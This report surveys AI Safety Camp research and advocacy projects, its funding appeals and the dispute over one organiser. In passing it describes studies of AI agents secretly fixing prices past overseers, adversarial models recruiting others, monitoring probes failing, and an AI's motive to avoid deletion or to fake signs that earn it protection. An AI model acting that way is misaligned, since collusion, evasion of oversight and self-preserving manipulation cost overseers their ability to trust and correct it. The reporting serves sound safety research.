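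The team reported that leading models can do this, though not reliably. The camp's post links to slides and a talk but gives no success rates, and *General Reasoning in LLMs*, the overview of the project's posts, lists the full write-up as forthcoming. According to that overview, the project lead considers the question settled and is 85% confident that language models will contribute meaningfully to AI research if progress continues as expected. Part of the lead's argument is that models tend to become reliable at things they can already do unreliably. The pilot's low scores come from models available in late 2024, and newer models need separate tests. In *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?*, Louapre (2026) gave 12 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, a similar task based on the card game Eleusis and found that they differed markedly in how readily they committed to a guess.

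### Soft optimisation

Benjamin Kolb's project was about what to do when an AI system's goal is slightly wrong. Designers usually train a system on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want, and a system that maximises the proxy tends to find the proxy's errors. Soft optimisation limits how hard the system optimises the proxy. Kolb had worked on the theory before. AI Safety Camp lists him on a 2023 team, led by Jeremy Gillen, that studied variations of the quantiliser, a soft optimisation method.

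A quantiliser needs a reference policy, a way of acting that is reasonably safe but not especially good. Suppose this policy picks evenly among 1,000 plans. The proxy scores 999 ordinary plans between 0 and 1, but one harmful plan exploits a flaw in the proxy and scores 10. A system that maximises the score always picks the harmful plan. A quantiliser set to the top 10% picks at random among the 100 best-scoring plans, so it picks the harmful one 1% of the time. However high a plan scores, this quantiliser is at most ten times as likely to pick it as the reference policy is.

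The usual alternative is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The system is rewarded with the proxy score but penalized for moving away from the reference policy, as measured by the KL divergence between the two. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under this scheme. This policy multiplies each option's reference probability by exp(R/β), where R is the score and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. An option's advantage therefore grows exponentially with its score. The methods compare as follows in the invented example.

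| Policy | Chance of the harmful plan | Average score when it picks an ordinary plan |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| Top-10% quantiliser | 1% | 0.95 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 93% | 0.58 |
| KL penalty, β = 4 | 1.1% | 0.52 |

The KL method hardly improves on the reference policy when its penalty is strong enough to match the quantiliser's risk. The example exaggerates this gap because the harmful plan's score is so extreme, and the gap narrows when the proxy's errors are smaller. Quantilisation also depends heavily on its reference policy. If the reference were harmful 5% of the time, the top-10% quantiliser could be harmful half the time. Applying quantilisation separately to each action weakens the guarantee further, because over three steps a harmful sequence could become a thousand times as likely as under the reference policy.

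Kolb's team built practical versions of quantilisation and compared them with the KL method. They struggled to find tests with a suitable reference policy and ended up with two: a conventional reinforcement-learning task with many steps, and a language-model task in which the model gives one response and gets one score. Their versions of quantilisation did better in both, which is encouraging for a method that people had discussed much more than they had tested. But AI Safety Camp doesn't say how large the advantage was or how success was measured, and the only output it lists is a short talk. With just one test of each type, the result could easily depend on the choice of test.

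### Technical and conceptual projects in the eleventh edition

Jobst Heitzig's project the following year also used soft optimisation. In AI Safety Camp's list for the eleventh edition, he argues that any agent maximising a utility function is dangerous unless its designers have found exactly the right function, and that such agents also tend to seek power. His agents would instead "softly" maximise a measure of long-term human power. To calculate this, an agent needs a good model of its surroundings and estimates of people's habits, social norms and rationality. It does not need to know what people want, because the measure covers a very wide range of possible goals. This avoids one hard problem, but the measure of power could also be wrong, and the proposal relies on soft maximisation to limit the damage.

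In his project AI 2037, Sahil claimed that AI will keep struggling with cognitive, practical and bodily integrity for some time, even as it becomes more intelligent. He cites the persistence of hallucinations as a similar oddity. The claim could easily become unfalsifiable, but Groundless Alignment asked participants to make specific conditional bets and forecasts, and to collect evidence on both sides. Matt Farr's project started from a position paper in which he argues that capable AI may propose new architectures that people find harder to interpret. His team was to formalise the argument and plan how to test it. Sean Herrington, who had been on Petillo's simulator team, wanted to find the smallest set of assumptions that would imply human extinction from AI. Such a list could be useful to both sides, since a sceptic could point to the assumption they reject.

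Most of the experimental projects aimed to detect something in existing models. Konstantinos Krampis planned to have AI agents collect and compare thousands of attribution graphs, diagrams showing which of a model's internal features contributed to an output. Recurring patterns might be reusable circuits, and his team would intervene on them to check whether they cause the behaviour. Justin Shenk wanted to tell from a model's reasoning whether it was planning for the next minute or the next decade. Adrians Skapars proposed to find out when probes, simple classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity, stop working.

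Other leads focused on how models behave. Martin Leitgab wanted to rank models' preferences by importance, including any preference for gaining power, and Yuqi Sun planned to search for inputs that trigger rare but catastrophic actions. Helena Tran's team planned to place AI agents in simulated markets to see whether they would fix prices, tacitly or by explicit agreement, and whether an overseer reading their written reasoning would notice. Anushri Eswaran proposed testing whether one adversarial model could recruit others that started out aligned. Ihor Kendiukhov, who had worked on the Bayesian study, led a project on AI control.

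Nell Watson's project followed her earlier work on an overseer for AI agents. She proposed a common protocol through which people and AI agents could state, compare and negotiate their values, with one layer written in compact symbols such as emoji. A shared notation would make disagreements easier to see, though two agents could still mean different things by the same symbol.

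## Pause and governance projects, and the dispute over them

In *Funding Case* (Ellen, Linsefors and Kralisch, 2024), the organisers told donors that Ellen coordinates the pause projects and Kralisch the conceptual and technical ones. Any organiser can accept a project without the others' approval, and all of them then support it. Linsefors explained that they agreed to this because they value variety, though not everyone likes every project. Ellen handles only logistics outside his own area, and after acceptance the leads run their projects with little involvement from any organiser.

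Ellen believes that people could never control fully autonomous AI well enough to stay safe. In comments on AI Safety Camp's appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, he wrote that, as an organiser, he was most excited by the prospect of more pause projects. He also worries about projects that treat the safety of large AI systems as obviously achievable, because companies could use them to make dangerous products look safe. He said these were his own opinions and that Kralisch and Linsefors would have theirs. Linsefors also supports all the pause projects and suggested listing them first on the camp's website, but she thinks technical alignment is worth attempting too. Kralisch has worked on simulator theory, agent foundations and more interpretable designs for AI, which suggests that he does not consider the technical problem hopeless. In the funding case, the three organisers agree that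 jobs at OpenAI are harmful on balance, and they are seriously concerned about jobs at its main competitors.

### Campaigns and policy work in the tenth edition

Chris Gerrby planned to write an official growth strategy for PauseAI. It would draw on movements that had grown quickly and explain how to gain volunteers, donors and protesters within six to twelve months. AI Safety Camp's summary of his team's work has no growth figures. The best test of the strategy would be PauseAI's membership some months after adopting it. Membership could also rise for other reasons, such as an alarming news story, so PauseAI would learn more by trying the tactics in some national chapters before others. Felix De Simone's project, which has no report, was to study how to lobby governments outside the United States and how to discuss a pause with strangers face to face.

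The Stop AI campaign, as described in AI Safety Camp's project list, aimed to have a million people a week see videos of up to a minute in which experts, celebrities and people in ordinary jobs explain why AI must stop. Each video would link to a regular call, where viewers could join a protest, donate, record their own video or invite three more people. The campaign could spread through these invitations alone, but only if enough people accept them. If everyone on a call invites three others, at least a third of those invited must join the next call to keep it as large without new viewers.

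Finn van der Velde and Sam Kirchner ran the campaign. They made short videos and tweets, gave presentations, and handed out flyers in San Francisco several days a week for three months, talking to thousands of people. This is a lot of work for two people, but the summary gives no count of views, calls or recruits, and no evidence that the conversations changed anyone's mind. Even a short follow-up survey of people who had taken a flyer would have helped.

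The organisers announced Building the Pause Button without a lead, but it ended up with a team of seven. Joep Meindertsma, the founder of PauseAI, is listed first and so probably led it. The plan was to write a white paper for policymakers at AI safety summits on a worldwide pause in training runs larger than GPT-4's. Training at that scale takes thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can carry out some stages of their production, so regulators could monitor those companies instead of every possible developer. The team reported studying the supply chain to find suitable points of intervention. However, controls on supply do little about chips that companies already own, and a limit on computing power becomes less effective as developers learn to train equally capable models with less of it.

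Marcel Mir Teijeiro's team of eight worked on a course about gaps in the law. The proposal covered copyright, privacy, liability, and automated decisions in employment, housing and the courts. The team's report focuses more on liability in high-stakes sectors. Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic tool from one company, which built it on another company's model, and the tool misses a cancer. If the law does not settle which of the three must pay, each has less reason to prevent the mistake. The course maps the parties involved and proposes ways to divide responsibility, on the premise that clear liability discourages reckless deployment. Its proposals can have that effect only if legislators and courts adopt something similar.

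Mir Teijeiro's own history is better evidence of what the camp can do for governance. He joined the ninth edition soon after a master's degree in law, to work on a technical tool for meeting the EU's requirements on copyright and training data. By his account, the project grew into a submission to a consultation by the EU's AI Office and drew interest from artists' organisations. When he gave this account, he was about to start a policy job in Brussels, and he called the camp his way into AI governance.

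Pooja Khatri's project asked whether giving AI systems certain rights could make humans safer. An AI that expects people to delete or exploit it, whatever it does, has little reason to cooperate. If it can keep something it values by cooperating, honesty may become the better choice. Her team looked for conditions that might justify such protection, including goal-directed agency and the AI's awareness of its own situation. They then divided possible rights into negative ones, such as freedom from harm, and positive ones, such as compensation or legal recognition.

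For now, the team favours voluntary standards, ethical codes and precautionary assessments. These are cautious policies, but they fit poorly with the safety argument, because a company can abandon a voluntary code, so an AI system would have little reason to rely on it. The team also acknowledges that nobody has a good way to measure AI suffering, and that rights could reward manipulative behaviour. A system might learn to display whatever signs earn it protection.

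### The attempt to prove that AI is uncontainable

Remmelt Ellen's project, *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability* (2024), was meant to settle whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) can be controlled. He objected that researchers had spent years looking for ways to control AGI on the assumption that enough control to prevent extinction must be possible. If that assumption is false, he wants the field to stop trying to make AGI safe and work on restricting it.

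The reasoning comes from Forrest Landry, an independent thinker who advised the team. In Ellen's short version, a more intelligent system needs more components, and the ways these can interact with each other and their surroundings multiply faster than any control system can follow. The system will therefore have effects that its controls cannot detect, predict or correct. Ellen argues that, over time, evolution will select for the effects that help the machinery persist and spread, and that the result will be lethal to humans.

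Landry had set this out in computer programs and a technical language of his own, which other researchers found hard to follow. Over five conversations with the researcher Anders Sandberg, he simplified it into a model that Sandberg then worked to put into mathematical notation. Sandberg describes this toy model as using functions that turn strings of ones and zeros into an output. "Hashiness" is how thoroughly a function mixes its input. A function that copies the first digit has almost none, while in a very hashy function, changing any digit can alter the output without an obvious pattern. One function stands for the AGI and another for the system meant to keep it aligned. The question is when the second can keep the first producing a desired output.

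Suppose a controller must guarantee in advance that a function never produces a bad output. If it can find no pattern, it has to try every input, which takes 8 trials for three binary digits and about a trillion for forty. But a controller that sees each input as it arrives can run the function on it first and block a bad result, which takes about as much computation as running the function once. So hashiness alone is not enough for the argument, which also relies on feedback over time between the AI, its controls and the outside world, and nobody can run that feedback in advance.

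Ellen planned to have at least one paper drafted by April 2025, with the model in mathematical notation and any proof by contradiction that followed from its premises. The team reported a first exploratory step towards finding which quantities matter for controlling an agent, and how quickly the resources needed for control grow with them. It left open whether the growth is linear, exponential or subject to sudden jumps, and the whole claim depends on which it is. If each added component requires the same amount of extra resources, a controller with ample resources can keep up for a long time, but if each one doubles the resources needed, twenty more components multiply them by about a million.

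Even the full proof would have established only that control of AGI must be incomplete, and people live with many systems they control incompletely. The argument also needed the claim that the uncontrolled effects converge on human extinction, which Ellen left to later work.

### Campaigns, consumers and permits in the eleventh edition

The next year's projects range from civil resistance to market design. In AI Safety Camp's list for the eleventh edition, a lead called Yakko recruits organisers for Stop AI, which demands a permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence. Yakko first argues that nobody can have experimental evidence, before building such a system, that it will stay safe forever. This is a reason for caution, but Yakko concludes that we must assume control is impossible. Few technologies could meet that standard, and failing to meet it doesn't make safety impossible. Yakko also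 argues that research places sufficient control beyond theoretical limits. A few months earlier, Ellen's team had been trying to prove something very similar and had not succeeded.

Two other leads proposed outreach projects. Dr Waku, who already made long videos about AI safety, proposed a channel of short videos on the risk of losing control of AI, with a target of 1,000 subscribers. Finn planned to contact hundreds of artists, teachers, religious leaders and others who oppose harms from AI, and unite them. Such an alliance could be large, but its members might want different things. For example, an illustrator who wants payment for training data could accept a licensing deal that does nothing about superintelligence.

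Ananthi Al Ramiah's project addresses the risks of such movements. She cites the critic Anton Leicht, who warns that a mass movement for AI safety could look artificial, fall under the control of its funders, or make incoherent demands. Her team planned to study earlier campaigns, including those on car safety and net neutrality, and then run survey experiments to find which messages increase public demand for responsible deployment without losing credibility. Of all the outreach projects, hers has the best plan for measuring an effect. But people's survey answers can differ from what they do, and the campaigns she would advise need people to act.

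Jonathan Kallay's first idea for giving consumers more leverage was to extend the scorecards that rate AI companies on safety and give more weight to whether a company's interests match the public's. Manuela García Toro's team was to review evidence of psychological harm from chatbots and therapy apps, then design two or three prototype remedies based on how other industries have reduced harm.

Will Petillo proposed building a systems model of the routes to a treaty pausing AI, mapping how causes reinforce or weaken each other. He wanted to find out what would have to happen for a treaty to become possible, and where PauseAI and its allies could have the most influence. He did not assume that a treaty was the best intervention.

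Joel Christoph's project assumes that governments already limit large training runs and that companies trade permits for them. Most designs for such markets assume perfect monitoring and honest reports. His simulation drops both assumptions and compares auctions with free permits for established companies under various audit rules. Suppose a company saves $10 million by hiding a training run, and an audit would catch it one time in five. The fine must exceed $50 million to make hiding the run unprofitable on average. When monitoring is noisy, regulators also risk fining an honest company. Work like this would be useful to anyone trying to implement a pause such as Meindertsma's.

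Luciana Ledesma's project was about governing AI agents while they run. She argues that periodic outside checks cannot keep up with agents that revise their own goals and interact with other agents, and that every organisation is now inventing its own rules. Her team would test whether open, standard components could serve as a shared public protocol.

### The appeals for money

The camp was short of money well before Kralisch arrived. In an earlier funding case, AI Safety Camp reported that it had frozen a year's salary for three staff and lost its operations coordinator. It raised $103,000 for the tenth edition, with $65,500 coming through Manifund, $7,500 from other private donors and $30,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculation grantors. The fund made no main grant, explaining that it had around 100 projects to consider and that money had become tighter after Open Philanthropy,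 a large grant-maker, stopped funding the rationalist community.

The table shows what the organisers asked for next.

| Appeal | Amount | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $15,000 | Support for 10 projects, without a full edition |
| December 2024 | $40,000 | An edition with 25 projects and two organisers |
| December 2024 | $70,000 | A third organiser and 35 projects |
| December 2024 | $300,000 | Stipends and 40 projects |
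| March 2026 | Up to $126,000 | Salaries, and up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing |
| March 2026 | $126,000 to $180,000 | Longer-term planning and an additional organiser |

The sums for 2024 are small because the organisers intended to live on very little. With $40,000 plus about $21,000 left over from earlier camps, Ellen and Kralisch would each have received $30,500. They argued that the camp was worth keeping because it trained newcomers cheaply and would cost more to restart later than to keep running. They also recommended it to donors who doubted the usual approaches to alignment, since it would support unconventional ones.

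When Remmelt Ellen published the second appeal, *We don't want to post again* (2025), the fundraiser had raised about $6,000 and would fail unless it reached $15,000 by 1 February. The organisers warned that they would probably take other work if it failed. The eleventh edition went ahead, with more than the 25 projects they had promised for $40,000.

A reader of the EA Forum version of AI Safety Camp's funding case suggested letting donors choose whether to fund technical research or advocacy. The reply was that the organisers spend more than half their time on communications and logistics, and that separate fundraising could set people within the camp against each other. In January, the organisers offered the choice to anyone giving more than $15,000.

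### Whether Ellen's role made the camp worse

Some readers of the January post on LessWrong did not want the camp to survive. One former participant had somewhat enjoyed an earlier edition but thought Ellen's campaigns against AI art and AI development probably made the programme harmful overall. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, considered stopping AI a reasonable aim, but wrote that he might have filled the funding gap if not for Ellen. He thought Ellen made incomprehensible arguments, stated false things with great confidence, and reacted badly when people tried to explain his mistakes. Habryka's best guess was that closing the camp would be slightly good, in the hope that somebody else would start a similar one.

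Habryka also said that many people close to the camp had told him it had got worse, and that he had come across at least three or four conversations in which possible applicants hesitated because of Ellen. Others could not check these claims. Applications for the tenth edition were up 65% on the previous one, so Ellen was evidently not driving away large numbers of people, though he could still have put off the experienced researchers whom Habryka was more likely to know. Habryka's scepticism also predated this dispute. When he assessed an earlier edition for a grant, he thought the leads were markedly weaker than in the past and was excited about only a small fraction of the teams.

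Linsefors replied that Ellen had never accepted a project that she would have rejected. This only partly answers Habryka, since she favours the pause projects herself and the camp accepts whatever meets a minimum standard. On Manifund she said she was not surprised that somebody might dislike most of the list, but she expected critics to disagree about which projects were bad. She also had a practical reason for keeping Ellen, who had stayed while other organisers came and went, and had done nearly all the fundraising. She estimated that without somebody committed for the long term, the camp would have about a 50% chance of closing each year. She thought Kralisch might take on that role one day, but that it was too early to say.

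Lucius Bushnaq, who credits the sixth edition with his start in AI safety, took a position between them. Habryka's account made him hesitate, but everything he had heard about recent camps was good, and he supported the fundraiser. He was more worried about Linsefors leaving. He thought Kralisch had a good chance of filling her place, because he knew that Kralisch had good technical knowledge and had heard that his first months as an organiser had gone well. Linsefors also vouched for Kralisch, but he had not yet run an edition without her, so the expectation rested on her judgment and Bushnaq's.

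Bushnaq nevertheless agreed with Habryka about Ellen's central argument. He and Ellen had debated uncontainability during the sixth edition, until Bushnaq gave up because he felt he was not getting through. As Ellen recalls it, Bushnaq held that a superintelligence would be powerful enough to control any of its effects that evolution could act on. Ellen replies that the number of possible effects outgrows any such power. Ellen objected, with some justice, that his critics were judging him without saying which step of the argument was wrong, though Habryka answered that people had already spent many hours on that. Ellen said he would be interested to see Habryka's response once a core part of the argument was in mathematical form. His team reported an exploratory result that year, but it was not yet strong enough to require a response from Habryka.

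Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, made a small donation in recognition of the camp's record but hesitated to give more, partly because he disliked the polarisation created by calls for a pause and might prefer AGI to arrive sooner. These doubts did not depend on who coordinated the campaigns. Ellen answered that a slower pace gives alignment researchers more time, and that most of the camp's projects were about safety research.

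### The plans announced in March 2026

The appeal for the twelfth edition asked for up to $126,000 for basic costs, compared with $40,000 to $70,000 for an edition without stipends in December 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund was matching donations until the end of March, with up to $90,000 still available. AI Safety Camp still directed questions about research to Kralisch and questions about pause projects to Ellen. The organisers were considering incubating crucial and neglected projects, particularly on slowing AI development. Erik Leklem, a member of Al Ramiah's team who was leaving a career in the US government for AI safety, donated partly for that purpose.

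The organisers planned to test the research assumptions in applications more strictly, to help participants judge which work matters. For the pause projects, this would mean asking whether a bigger movement really changes policy, or whether superintelligence is impossible to control. But each organiser can accept projects alone, and Ellen already believes that superintelligence is impossible to control. Unless Kralisch or somebody else also examines the proposals in Ellen's area, the test could be weakest on that assumption, which critics of the camp dispute most.
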